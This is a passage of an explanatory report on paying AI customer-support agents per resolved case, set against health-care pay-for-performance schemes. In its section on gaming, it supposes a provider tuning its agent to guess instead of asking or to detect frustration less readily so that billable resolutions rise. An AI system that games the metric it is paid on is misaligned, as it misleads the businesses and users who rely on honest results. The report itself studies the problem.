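Sreenivas and Larson also simulated a payer and a provider that learned by trial and error, using data from open models on maths and general knowledge questions. Both ended up close to the strategies the theory predicts. Real companies would find it harder, because they would have to agree on what each result was worth.

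All three contracts also assume that the payer can set the terms, but most AI companies publish a price list that customers can only accept or reject. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power will get contracts based on results. A small shop probably couldn't get one, though a hospital chain might.

### When stopping early goes wrong

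Paying for results should discourage unnecessary work, but it is hard to know in advance which work is unnecessary. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated employees supervising a coding agent, with language models playing both parts. They told some of the employees to keep asking for more work, and others to get a correct result as cheaply as possible.

| Software tasks | Keep working | Stop early |
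|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 21,100 | 9,400 |
| Success overall | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Success on easy tasks | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Success on medium tasks | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Success on hard tasks | 39.8% | 25.0% |

Stopping early used less than half the tokens and succeeded almost as often overall, but it did much worse on hard tasks. Two examples show why. In one, the agent's first attempt was correct under both instructions, but the persistent employee requested more tests and documentation and used 33,602 tokens, compared with 7,696 for the employee who stopped early. In the second, both first attempts were wrong. The persistent employee asked whether the change would break existing code, which led the agent to fix it, while the other employee approved the faulty version.

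Xu and colleagues prescribed both behaviours in their prompts, so the study doesn't show that prices cause either one. When they stated only the goal, without rules about when to continue, the difference in efficiency was small and could have been due to chance.

A success fee could still give a provider a reason to stop too early. Suppose the provider has failed at a hard task and could try again for $0.50 with a 20% chance of success. If the fee is $2.00, another attempt brings in $0.40 on average, which is less than it costs, so the provider gives up. If solving the task is worth $10 to the payer, that attempt would have been worth $2.00 to them on average.

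## What counts as success when an AI agent is paid per resolved case?

A success fee works only if the payer and the provider agree on what success is. Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent about a late parcel, reads the answer and closes the window. They may have got what they needed or given up, but the provider's billing rules have to count the conversation as either resolved or unresolved.

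Fin's rules are public, and its customers have argued about them publicly. In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy Fin's maker, formerly called Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). The sale closed on 10 September, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026).

### Fin's rules

Fin charges $0.99 for either of two kinds of resolution, and at most once per conversation. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help.

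| What happens | Does the shop pay? |
|---|---|
| The customer thanks Fin for its answer | Yes |
| The customer leaves after an answer without a word, satisfied or not | Yes |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Fin cancels the charge |
| The customer asks for a human | No, with one exception |
| Fin detects frustration and brings in a human | No |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | No |
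| Fin completes a Procedure that the shop designed to end with a human | Yes |
| Staff step in after Fin's answer, before the customer asks for more help | Yes |

A Procedure is a set of instructions for one kind of request. A shop might use one to have Fin collect the order number and a photo of the damaged item, then pass the case to staff. Fin charges for this handoff, which seems fair because it has done useful work. But Fin doesn't charge when it hands over a conversation under the shop's general escalation rules. Two shops could therefore get much the same handoff, and only the one that put the instruction in a Procedure would pay.

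The exception for people who ask for a human is harder to defend. A shop can have Fin collect information before the transfer. If the customer asks for a person, Fin asks for details instead, and the customer gives up, Fin counts the conversation as resolved and charges the shop. This seems inconsistent with the same help page's assurance that a shop never pays when a customer has asked for a human.

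Sher acknowledges that Fin charges for a frustrated customer who simply leaves, and advises shops to set rules that bring in a human sooner. Other descriptions are less careful. The introduction to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an interview with two Intercom managers, says that Fin charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked.

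### One month's invoice

Suppose Fin handles 10,000 conversations for a shop in a month. Customers confirm the answer in 3,000 of them and leave without replying to it in another 2,500. Fin passes the other 4,500 to a human free of charge. The shop pays for 5,500 resolutions at $0.99 each, or $5,445. If only confirmed resolutions counted, it would pay $2,970.

So 45% of the bill depends on what silence means. The cost of each customer who really got help depends on it too:

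| Silent customers who got help | Customers helped in total | Cost per customer helped |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,500 | $0.99 |
| Three-quarters | 4,875 | $1.12 |
| Half | 4,250 | $1.28 |
| A quarter | 3,625 | $1.50 |
| None | 3,000 | $1.82 |

The shop could estimate which row it is in by asking 200 of the silent customers the next day whether they still had the problem. If everyone answered, the result would probably be within seven percentage points of the truth. But many wouldn't answer, and those who did might be the angriest.

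Charging only for confirmed resolutions would also cause problems. Many satisfied customers close the chat without saying thank you, and Fin's vendor would earn nothing for helping them. The vendor would have to charge $1.82 per confirmed resolution to earn the same revenue, and it would have a reason to pester customers for thanks, some of which would be mere politeness.

The bill also grows as the agent improves. Fin's makers claim an average resolution rate of 76%, which would bring this shop's bill to $7,524. The shop may be glad to pay that if its staff cost more, but the changing bill is hard to budget for. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, told Stripe that this loss of predictability was the biggest challenge of outcome-based pricing. Intercom responded by selling resolutions in annual bundles, which let a tax business, for example, use most of its bundle in April.

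### Staff who stepped in

In January 2025, a company that makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums complained on Intercom's forum about paying for Fin's mistakes (bosbeest, 2025, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*). When the equipment fails, a queue builds up and the venue loses money. The company's staff watched Fin's conversations and stepped in with the right answer when Fin sent a venue a list of useless steps. Intercom counted these conversations as resolved by Fin because the venue had not yet asked for a human.

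According to the customer, Intercom's reason was that a business could otherwise avoid paying by having its staff step in after every correct answer from Fin, before the user could confirm it. The customer understood this but objected to the alternative, which was to watch a stressed venue work through the wrong steps until someone there clicked the button for a human. During a later server outage, the customer replied to every affected venue at once and paid about a dollar for each reply.

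Intercom's support engineers first suggested improving the help articles that Fin draws on. In May one of them agreed that stepping in "should be seen as good judgment, not something to be penalized". On 21 May, Intercom announced at a public event that a reply from staff would cancel the charge, but it soon withdrew the announcement. O'Reilly explained on the forum that the company had described its billing wrongly, though the customer pointed out that the new rule had appeared on a huge slide beside the chief product officer. A reply from staff still does not cancel the charge.

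*Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025) also describes the same customer's check of four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, but the customer judged that it hadn't solved nine of those. The resolution rate was therefore 17.5% by the customer's count and 40% by Fin's. If Intercom charged for all 16, each real solution cost $2.26. The sample is small and comes from a shop that deals with faults unusually hard to diagnose from help articles, and the customer was already annoyed when judging the tickets. But the shop's own staff had to notice the errors, and a shop that left Fin to work alone would have seen only the 40% figure.

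### How each side could game the rule

Another customer on the forum proposed that Intercom let staff override Fin for free and investigate accounts that did so unusually often. This compromise would require some monitoring, but it would protect honest shops, which under the present rule have to pay because Intercom suspects that customers might abuse free overrides.

Shops can still pay less by moving handoff instructions out of Procedures and into the general settings, or by telling Fin to offer a human as soon as a problem appears. Neither is dishonest, and offering a human early may be good service.

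The provider has more options because it designs the agent. Suppose a user writes only "it doesn't work". Fin earns $0.99 if it guesses which product they mean and they leave, but nothing if it asks and they leave. Guessing doesn't always pay, because a bad guess may lead the user to ask for a human, and Fin then loses the fee. But choosing versions by resolution count could still produce an agent that asks too few questions. Fin's software also decides when a customer is frustrated enough for a free transfer, and a less sensitive detector would bring in more money from people who leave in silence. There is no evidence that Fin's engineers have tuned the detector this way.

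### Zendesk's judge

Zendesk, a rival helpdesk software company, has a language model check each case before it charges. Under rules it introduced on 18 May 2026, the model reads the conversation after 72 hours without further contact from the customer and decides whether the agent met the request. If so, the case is a "verified resolution" and the shop pays. Otherwise it is a "contained resolution", which is free, as are cases that end with a human.

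Zendesk says other companies wrongly count a conversation as resolved when a customer asks about the status of a refund and is told only that refunds take five to seven days. If the customer then left, Fin's rule would result in a charge, while a competent judge should reject the case.

Most of Zendesk's restriction on billing is not new, though The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* presents it that way. Zendesk's earlier rules for a pricing model it introduced in August 2024 already required an AI evaluation, and its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) says customers will "continue" to pay only for verified resolutions. Zendesk did stop charging for one kind of automatic reply, and it now counts contained resolutions as well as verified ones in its headline automation rate.

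Suppose half of the silent customers in the earlier invoice got help, so that Fin billed for 4,250 people it had helped and 1,250 it hadn't. If a judge approved 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, there would be 4,075 verified resolutions. The Next Web puts Zendesk's price at roughly $1.20 to $1.50 per resolution, so the shop would pay between $4,890 and $6,113. Fin's bill was $5,445, so the stricter definition doesn't clearly save the shop money.

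The judge does change what the provider earns from doing the job well. Under Fin's rule, the provider earns $0.99 from a customer who leaves without saying anything, whether or not the answer helped. With this judge and a price of $1.35, it earns an average of $1.22 from a customer who got help and $0.27 from one who didn't. The judge therefore improves what Gibbons calls the metric's alignment.

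The bill then depends on the judge. A Zendesk press release (2026) describes resolutions as "independently confirmed by a dedicated AI evaluation model". That model may be separate from the agent that answered the customer, but Zendesk runs both and sends the bill. If an update made the judge slightly more lenient, approving 95% of the good cases and 30% of the bad ones, the shop's bill would rise by about $456 a month, or 8%, with no change in the service.

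Shops can check some of this. Since May, Zendesk (2026) has listed the individual tickets behind each shop's usage, and it lets users of one version of its agent read why the judge approved a conversation. A manager won't read 4,000 explanations a month but could read a random sample of 100. However, the judge evaluates only the text, so a conversation may look perfect even if the agent promises a refund that never arrives.

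A judge run by the shop would have the opposite bias, since the shop saves money whenever the judge rejects a case. The two sides could instead agree on a few hundred conversations that people have already labelled, and test every new version of the judge on them before using it for billing. The provider would have to keep those conversations out of the judge's training data.

### Salesforce, HubSpot and OpenAI

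Salesforce has changed its unit of payment twice since it launched Agentforce, its platform for building AI agents, in autumn 2024.

| From | Unit | List price | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Conversation | $2 | The shop pays |
| May 2025 | Action, such as updating a record | $0.10 | The shop pays |
| July 2026 | Resolution | $2 | The shop doesn't pay |

Customers found the first price expensive and hard to forecast, according to The Next Web. Salesforce instead said it switched to charging per action because some jobs are worth more than others. It sold credits at $500 per 100,000, and each action used 20 credits (Salesforce, 2025).

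The price per resolution applies to Help Agent, a ready-made support agent that Salesforce announced in June 2026. Salesforce says its own help site has used Agentforce for 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70% of them. At that rate, $2 per resolution works out to $1.40 per conversation, 30% less than the original price. Paying per action would still be cheaper for a business whose conversations averaged fewer than 14 actions, but the business would also pay for conversations the agent failed to resolve.

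Salesforce promises no charge if the customer "asks for a human or walks away unhappy". It lists negative feedback as a sign of unhappiness, but doesn't explain in the announcement how the system would recognise an unhappy person who gives none. Mansfield, a consultant who helps companies negotiate with software vendors, advises them to write the definition of the outcome into the order form, with examples from their own business, a way to verify the bill and a procedure for disputes. CX Today's *Salesforce’s Outcome-Based Pricing* warns that this definition "becomes the entire contract".

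Charging nothing for failed cases also leaves room for abuse. Martin, in *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift*, points out that someone could use Help Agent repeatedly and claim to be dissatisfied each time, leaving Salesforce to pay for the computing. An ordinary shopper has little reason to do this, but the shop saves $2 on each complaint and could design its feedback form to encourage them.

HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer service software, made a bigger price cut. Since 14 April 2026, it has charged $0.50 per resolved conversation. It used to charge $1 for every conversation, according to MarTech's *HubSpot moves to outcome-based pricing for some Breeze AI agents*. HubSpot says it resolves 65% of conversations. If that is right, a shop with 10,000 conversations a month now pays $3,250 a month instead of $10,000. HubSpot also charges $1 for each sales lead its other agent recommends.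 It calls both prices outcome-based, but by Bain's test the price per lead is a price for output.

Much less is known about OpenAI's contracts. In late August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some major customers could pay only when the AI completed a task, such as handling a support conversation. The report relied on one person with direct knowledge, according to the Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin (2026). OpenAI partly confirmed it on 7 September, when its finance chief, Friar, said the company was testing charges based on results, according to the Chinese business news site Jiemian (2026). The prices, the customers and the definition of a completed task are not public. The definition matters most, since OpenAI also sells agents for long jobs in which people can reasonably disagree about whether the work is finished.

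### Why customer service came first

Bain explains customer support's early lead in outcome-based pricing by calling a resolved conversation "observable, attributable, and contractible". The shop and the provider can both read the conversation. If no human took part, the result is due to the agent. The two sides can also write a rule that a computer applies thousands of times a day. Most other work fails at least one of these conditions. Companies often dispute which advertisement led to a sale, decisions about staff involve many people and systems, and nobody has a consistent measure of a programmer's productivity.

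O'Reilly told Stripe that shops often have a good idea of what a resolution by their human staff costs, so they can easily judge Fin's price of $0.99 per resolution. When Fin launched in 2023, shops distrusted AI agents and hesitated to pay for conversations that might fail. The company also had its own reason to avoid charging per seat. If Fin worked well, a customer with 1,000 support staff might eventually need only 200, and the company would lose most of that customer's seat revenue.

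Bain's first condition is only partly met, because the vendor and the buyer can see that a customer stopped writing but not why. Fin, Zendesk and Salesforce have each written a rule that can go in a contract, but the three rules could produce different bills for the same month of conversations. An agent that resets passwords comes closer to meeting all three of Bain's conditions.

### Has it made the agents better?

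Charging per resolution gives a provider a strong reason to improve its agent, because it loses money on failures. Under this pricing, O'Reilly said, "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates". The company trained its own model for customer support, and Rike and Buchanan report its chief executive as saying that Fin, which once lost money on each resolution, now earns the margins of ordinary software.

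But language models improved greatly over the same years, and so did agents sold by the seat or the token. The 76% average is also the company's own figure, and if it follows the billing rule, it includes people who left without confirming that their problem was solved. The total could therefore rise even as the share of confirmed resolutions fell.

The evidence that people find it harder to reach a human is just as weak. One firm on the Intercom forum had asked its staff not to step in until customers clicked the button for a human. This left some customers waiting with wrong answers, but the firm did it to train Fin and believed it wasn't paying for such cases anyway. The photo equipment company chose to pay rather than make people wait. It also said Intercom's support staff had told it that the "That helped" and "Talk to Human" buttons were being phased out. Customers can type a request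 for a person instead, but some may not realise this. Nothing shows whether billing influenced the decision.

All of this evidence comes from companies that sell the agents and from a few of their customers. None of it compares agents paid per resolution with similar agents paid another way, so it can't show what effect the pricing had.

When Zendesk introduced per-resolution pricing in 2024, many shops already using its software moved to the new pricing only when their contracts came up for renewal. A researcher with access to Zendesk's records could compare shops that had already moved with those still waiting, and count how many users came back with the same problem within a week and how long they took to reach a person. This could show how the pricing changed the shops' behaviour, such as how prominently they offered a human. It would miss most of Zendesk's changes to the agent itself,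 since shops on both kinds of contract probably got the same improvements, or the same tricks, at the same time.

### The person who gets the help doesn't pay

Billing disputes are between the provider and the shop, and a user whose question went unanswered has no part in them. A better definition of a resolved case protects the shop from paying for cases the agent didn't resolve, but it doesn't necessarily get the user an answer.

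Suppose a conversation with a human costs the shop $5. A user who gives up after a bad answer from Fin costs it $0.99, so the shop saves about $4 compared with helping that person properly. Under Zendesk's rules the shop saves even more, because it pays $1.35 for a user the agent helped but nothing for a contained case, where the user left with the problem unsolved. The judge gives Zendesk a reason to help that person, but the shop still has a small financial reason to accept the failure. The new headline rate makes this easier to overlook. In the example with the imaginary judge, adding the 1,425 contained cases raises the rate from 41% to 55%, and a manager who reports it may be counting most of the people who gave up as successes.

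How much this matters depends on what the user can do next. An online shop that ignores a customer may lose their next order, which is probably worth more than the $4. An airline that owes a passenger a refund already has the money, and the passenger may not fly again for a year.

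## What happened when health care was paid by results?

In health care, too, the person who gets the help often doesn't pay for it, because a government or an insurer covers most of the bill. Patients can also rarely judge whether a doctor chose the right treatment. Governments have tried for more than twenty years to improve care by paying for results, and researchers have used government records to follow millions of patients and see what changed.

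### Three ways to pay for care

Under fee-for-service, a doctor or hospital earns money for each treatment, so an unnecessary scan pays as well as a necessary one. Under capitation, the payer pays a fixed sum for each patient, however much care that patient needs. Pay for performance adds a bonus or penalty based on measured quality or results, usually on top of fee-for-service or capitation. Value-based care is a broader term for health care in which payment depends partly on quality, outcomes or total cost.

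| Health care | Closest AI pricing | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Usage-based, such as a price per token | Doing more than the person needs |
| Capitation | Flat subscription | Doing too little, or attracting people who need little |
| Pay for performance | Outcome-based | Improving the measure instead of the result |

Capitation also has good effects. MedPAC is a commission that advises Congress on Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) argues that fixed payments encourage insurers to cut unnecessary services and offer more preventive care. A flat subscription has the same advantage over a price per token.

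Doctors face restraints that AI companies don't. A doctor needs a licence, can lose it, and owes the patient a duty that no payment contract removes. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that patients rely on such duties because they can't judge the care they buy. Nobody needs a licence to build a support agent, so an incentive that distorts doctors' behaviour might distort an AI company's more.

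Prices also matter less to patients than to shops buying AI agents. Insurance hides most of the cost from patients, and someone having a heart attack goes to the nearest hospital. A shop can compare Fin's price with Zendesk's and switch, so competition may correct some faults that only regulators can correct in medicine. But the shop's customers can't choose which agent they talk to.

Medical bonuses and penalties are usually small, too. Medicare can cut a hospital's payments by at most 3% for readmissions, while Fin's makers earn nothing from a conversation without a billable result. In the worked example of gaming, losses from a bad metric grew quickly as the rate rose. The medical evidence may therefore understate how hard an AI provider will try to raise its metric.

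### Penalties for readmissions

*The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Ody and Cutler, 2019) reports that roughly one in five Medicare admissions led to another within 30 days. Medicare also paid for the second stay, so a hospital that sent someone home too early could earn more than one that got the treatment right. In March 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program to reverse this incentive. Medicare began cutting payments in October 2012, at first for readmissions after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

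For each condition, Medicare estimates how many readmissions to expect given the patients' age, sex and other illnesses. The health economist Atul Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, studied the programme in detail (this is not the Gupta who counted AI price lists). Gupta's appendix gives the penalty as

penalty rate = [sum over conditions of max(0, r − 1) × b] / B

Here r is the hospital's readmissions divided by the expected number, b is what Medicare paid the hospital for patients with that condition, and B is what Medicare paid it for all inpatients. Medicare cuts all of the hospital's inpatient payments by this rate, up to a limit that rose from 1% in 2012 to 3% in 2015.

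Suppose a hospital receives $100 million a year from Medicare, including $5 million for 500 heart failure admissions at $10,000 each. Medicare expects 100 of those patients to come back within a month, but 110 do. Then r is 1.1, the penalty rate is 0.5%, and the hospital loses $500,000. That is $50,000 for each of the ten extra readmissions, five times what Medicare pays for one. If only 90 patients had come back, the hospital would have received no bonus and would have lost the income from the readmissions it prevented. So hospitals with more readmissions than expected have a very strong incentive to reduce them, while the rest have a slight incentive not to.

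Parduhn (2026) reports in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* that about 80% of hospitals face a penalty this fiscal year, up from 78%. The increase is weak evidence about whether care is getting worse, because Medicare judges hospitals against each other. A hospital can improve and still lose money if it falls behind the others on even one condition.

### How much of the fall was real?

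Readmission rates fell after 2010, and they fell most for the conditions and hospitals the programme targeted. Early studies treated this as a success, but the official rate is adjusted for how ill patients appear from their recorded diagnoses. If 20 of 100 patients return and Medicare expected 20, the hospital is average. If its staff record more diagnoses and Medicare expects 22, the same 20 readmissions make the hospital look better than average.

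*Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) found that something like this had happened by accident. In November 2010, the electronic claim form had room for ten diagnoses, and 81% of admissions listed nine or ten. Medicare then introduced a form with room for 25, and by January 2011, 70% of admissions listed eleven or more.

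After the law passed, the adjusted rate for targeted conditions fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster than its earlier trend. When Ody and colleagues counted only the first nine diagnoses on each form, the extra fall shrank by 48%, to 0.54 points a year. They attribute the change in coding to the new form rather than to gaming, because almost all of it came within about two months.

The remaining fall was 1.35 percentage points over 30 months, from a starting rate of about 20.5%. However, readmissions fell by a similar proportion for conditions the programme didn't cover and at small hospitals it exempted. Ody and colleagues conclude that the programme either had no effect or improved care everywhere by about half as much as people had thought.

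Hospitals could also keep a returning patient under observation. The patient may spend a night in a hospital bed, but the hospital records no admission, so the stay doesn't count as a readmission. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* found that these stays doubled for the targeted conditions, though they still made up less than 3% of returns to hospital. Counting them as readmissions halved the apparent fall. It also made the difference between targeted and other conditions, which had been only 0.35 percentage points, statistically insignificant.

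The strongest evidence that the penalties worked comes from Atul Gupta, who compared hospitals that stood to lose different amounts. Hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and quality improvement accounted for about half. In an earlier version of the paper, Gupta identifies the other mechanism as a change in which patients hospitals chose to admit. *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that hospitals with more Medicare patients did not improve more than others. But a hospital full of Medicare patients may face no penalty, so Gupta's comparison better reflects the incentive managers faced.

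Published estimates of the effect range from almost nothing to about one percentage point. The programme probably prevented some readmissions, but fewer than the official figures first suggested. The claim form episode is also a warning for anyone who tracks an AI agent's success rate, because a change in what counts as success, like Zendesk's, can raise the rate even if the agent performs no better.

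### The dispute over deaths

A hospital can also lower its readmissions by turning away people who need to come back. In 2018, Wadhera and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that the programme was associated with more deaths within 30 days of discharge among patients treated for heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those treated for heart attacks.

The argument since then has largely been about what would have happened without the programme. For pneumonia, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* found that deaths after discharge were already rising before 2010 and that the trend didn't change significantly afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell throughout. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* also found that pneumonia deaths were close to the number predicted from earlier trends.

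The same study found more worrying results for heart failure. Deaths among white patients were 0.67 percentage points above the projection, or about one extra death for every 150 patients. The gap among Black patients was 0.30 points, which could be due to chance. Atul Gupta found that the penalties reduced deaths among heart attack patients.

So the evidence of harm is weak for pneumonia and unresolved for heart failure, while heart attack patients seem to have benefited. The same penalty formula may have improved care for one illness and worsened it for another. Medicare could not have learned this from readmissions alone, because a patient who dies at home is not counted as a readmission.

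### Points for family doctors

The UK tried a much larger incentive in 2004, when its National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which came to provide about a quarter of family doctors' income. A practice could earn up to 1,050 points for things like checking the blood sugar of patients with diabetes. For an average-sized practice, each point was worth about £76 in the first year and £125 in the second.

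Most clinical targets paid more as a practice treated a larger share of its eligible patients, between a lower and an upper threshold. Suppose a blood pressure target carries 19 points, with thresholds of 25% and 70%, and a practice has 100 patients with heart disease. If 60 have their blood pressure under control, the practice earns

19 × (60 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 14.8 points

or about £1,850 at the second year's rate. Getting ten more patients under control would earn all 19 points, worth £2,375.

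Doctors could also exclude patients from the count, for example if they were too frail for the treatment or had refused it. Without this rule, the scheme would have paid doctors to press unsuitable drugs on patients. But excluding 15 of the 40 patients whose blood pressure was still too high would raise the practice's score from 60% to 71%, and earn the same £2,375 without helping anyone.

Doctors used this power to exclude patients fairly sparingly. Doran and colleagues (2008) found that the typical English practice excluded about 5% of patients, and estimated that exclusions accounted for roughly 1.5% of the scheme's cost. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010) did find signs of gaming in Scotland, where practices that had fallen short of an upper threshold tended to exclude more patients the next year. But many practices treated far more patients than they needed to for full payment, probably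 in large part because of professional pride, which an AI company's billing software doesn't have.

Doran and colleagues showed in 2011 that care was already improving before the scheme began. Improvement sped up on 22 of 23 paid measures in the first year and then levelled off. Two years later, care that earned no points was worse than expected from the earlier trend, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory would suggest.

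In 2014 the health service stopped paying for some of the measures. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 measures that lost their payments with six that kept them, using complete records from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded quality fell on all 12 measures within a year, most steeply for health advice, where one measure fell by about 62 percentage points.

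Doctors may have kept giving advice but stopped recording it. That explanation is less convincing for blood tests, because laboratory results usually reach the patient's record automatically. Three years later, the Jersey Evening Post reported, thyroid tests were down by 9.2% and blood sugar tests for people with serious mental illness by 37.5%. Four of the six measures that kept their payments showed no clinically important change. So the payments had produced some real care as well as a lot of record-keeping, and much of both stopped when the payments ended.

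Earlier removals had caused no such drop. Some of them ended payment for measuring blood pressure while the scheme still paid for controlling it, which requires measuring it. A payer who wants to retire a metric might therefore do better to keep paying for a result that depends on the same work.

### Paying more for sicker patients

More than half of the people eligible for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, now choose it. The government pays insurers a fixed sum per member, on average $16,242 in 2026. If the sum were the same for everyone, an insurer would make the most money by attracting healthy people and avoiding the sick. Economists call this cream-skimming, and it also occurs in job programmes that pay for each person placed in work.

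To stop insurers from avoiding sick people, Medicare uses risk adjustment, which pays insurers more for members whose recorded illnesses predict higher costs. But the insurers report those illnesses themselves, as Geruso and Layton (2014) point out in *Upcoding or Selection?* Risk adjustment therefore also rewards them for making members look sicker.

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, uses the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His insurer receives $12,000 a year for an average member.

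| | Diabetes and heart failure | With severe obesity added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights for age, sex and illnesses | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Final risk score | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Annual payment | $10,943 | $12,911 |

The final score is lower than the sum because Medicare divides by 1.067 to keep the average at 1, then reduces the result by 5.9% to allow for insurers' more thorough coding. The insurer finds the extra diagnosis by searching the man's medical records and receives almost $2,000 more, whether or not anyone treats his obesity.

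The extra diagnosis may be accurate. Insurers may also list illnesses that ordinary Medicare doctors leave out because they gain nothing by recording them. Economists call the resulting inflation upcoding, whether or not anyone has lied. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in ordinary Medicare.

MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14%) more on members of private plans in 2026 than it would if they were in ordinary Medicare. About $22 billion of this comes from coding, and $57 billion comes from selection, because the people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. Without these two effects, the plans would cost about $3 billion less than ordinary Medicare. Risk adjustment therefore leaves much of the selection problem unsolved, and insurers have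 learned to profit from the adjustment itself.

Insurers dispute the size of the coding problem. In 2025 their trade association, AHIP, argued in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, would have raised the 5.9% deduction if it had believed MedPAC. But the decision not to raise the deduction is weak evidence that it is high enough. CMS staff have also produced a lower estimate than MedPAC, 1.5% to 2% after the deduction compared with 4%. KFF considers the two estimates compatible because the staff used 2022 data and coding tends to intensify over time.

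Medicare has had some success in countering this with a new formula, phased in between 2024 and 2026, that gives less weight to some of the diagnoses insurers had recorded most eagerly. MedPAC credits the formula with much of the drop in its estimate of the total excess, from 20% in 2025 to 14% in 2026. KFF cites an analysis of the first two years which found that insurers passed on only 17% to 24% of the expected cut to members, though they had warned that members would lose benefits. The change follows Geruso's advice in UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015) to put less weight on the conditions that are easiest to manipulate.

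An AI provider could face the same temptation if it charged more for harder cases. Suppose a shop pays $0.99 for a simple resolution and $3 for a complex one, and the provider's software classifies them. Reclassifying 10% of the 5,500 resolutions in the earlier invoice as complex would add about $1,100 to the monthly bill. A higher price for hard cases would still be useful, because a flat price gives the provider a reason to neglect them. The shop could limit this inflation by basing the price on something the provider doesn't control, such as the value of the customer's order.

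Medicare Advantage also pays for performance directly. Plans with high star ratings will receive about $16 billion in bonuses in 2026. Because 64% of members are in a plan that gets a bonus, the bonus does little to identify the best plans. MedPAC says the ratings don't give people meaningful information about the quality of care.

### Savings compared with what?

The broadest test of these ideas is a decade of Medicare experiments that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reviewed in 2023. A new innovation centre started a series of payment and care models between 2011 and 2020, and only six of the 49 with available evaluations produced statistically significant savings. The centre spent $7.9 billion running the models and reduced spending on care by $2.6 billion, leaving the government about $5.4 billion worse off. CBO had expected the centre to save $2.8 billion. The review covers only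 the financial effects, so some models may have been worth their cost because they improved care.

One of the successes was a fairly pure form of payment by results. In nine states, Medicare raised or lowered its payments to home nursing agencies based on how well they performed relative to others in the same state. This saved $0.9 billion in five years, and Medicare has since extended it nationwide. Another successful program saved $1.1 billion over five years by requiring approval before regular, non-emergency ambulance trips. Checking a service before paying for it can be a good alternative to designing an incentive.

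CBO says the savings were small partly because nearly all the models were voluntary, so hospitals and doctors joined the ones they expected to profit from and left when they lost money. Another reason it gives is that some took part in several models at once, with conflicting incentives. In *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, Barr (2026) also blames the mixed results of value-based care on clinics that lack the data systems and staff to respond to the incentives.

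Accountable care organisations (ACOs) have a better reputation. These are groups of doctors and hospitals that take joint responsibility for a set of patients and keep part of the savings if care costs less than a target. Medicare's main programme has grown to 511 ACOs, according to CMS's *2026 Medicare Accountable Care Organization Initiatives Participation Highlights*. In November, *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026) reported record savings of $7.4 billion for 2025, of which Medicare kept $2.5 billion.

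Those figures depend on the target, though. Suppose Medicare sets a target of $10,000 per patient, the group spends $9,600, and they split the $400 difference. Medicare appears to save $200. But if the group would have spent $9,700 without the programme, the programme reduced costs by only $100 and Medicare paid the group $200, a net loss of $100. CBO warns that savings measured against a target can hide such a loss, and it gives more weight to studies that compare ACO patients with similar patients elsewhere.

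Those studies still find savings, but much smaller ones. In 2015, doctor-led groups saved Medicare $256 million after bonuses, while hospital-led groups cost it $112 million. The difference makes sense because a hospital loses income when it prevents an admission, and an independent doctor doesn't. An AI company that sells both tokens and outcomes has a similar conflict if its agent's success would reduce the customer's token bill.

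More recent comparisons are scarce because so many doctors now take part in some payment experiment that researchers struggle to find an unaffected group. The doctors who join may also have cut costs anyway. In two of the three studies CBO found on this point, the estimated savings changed when researchers accounted for that possibility.

From 2028, a new Medicare model to reduce the cost of joint replacements will be mandatory nationwide, according to *Medicare finalizes 2.3% hospital inpatient pay raise for 2027* (Halleman, 2026). Hospitals that expect to lose money won't be able to stay out, but there will be no hospitals outside the programme to compare them with. *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, by one of the researchers behind the British study, suggests that payers could get round this by choosing at random who gets an incentive first. An AI company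 could easily do the same with its customers' contracts.

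## What happened when job programmes and engine makers were paid by results?

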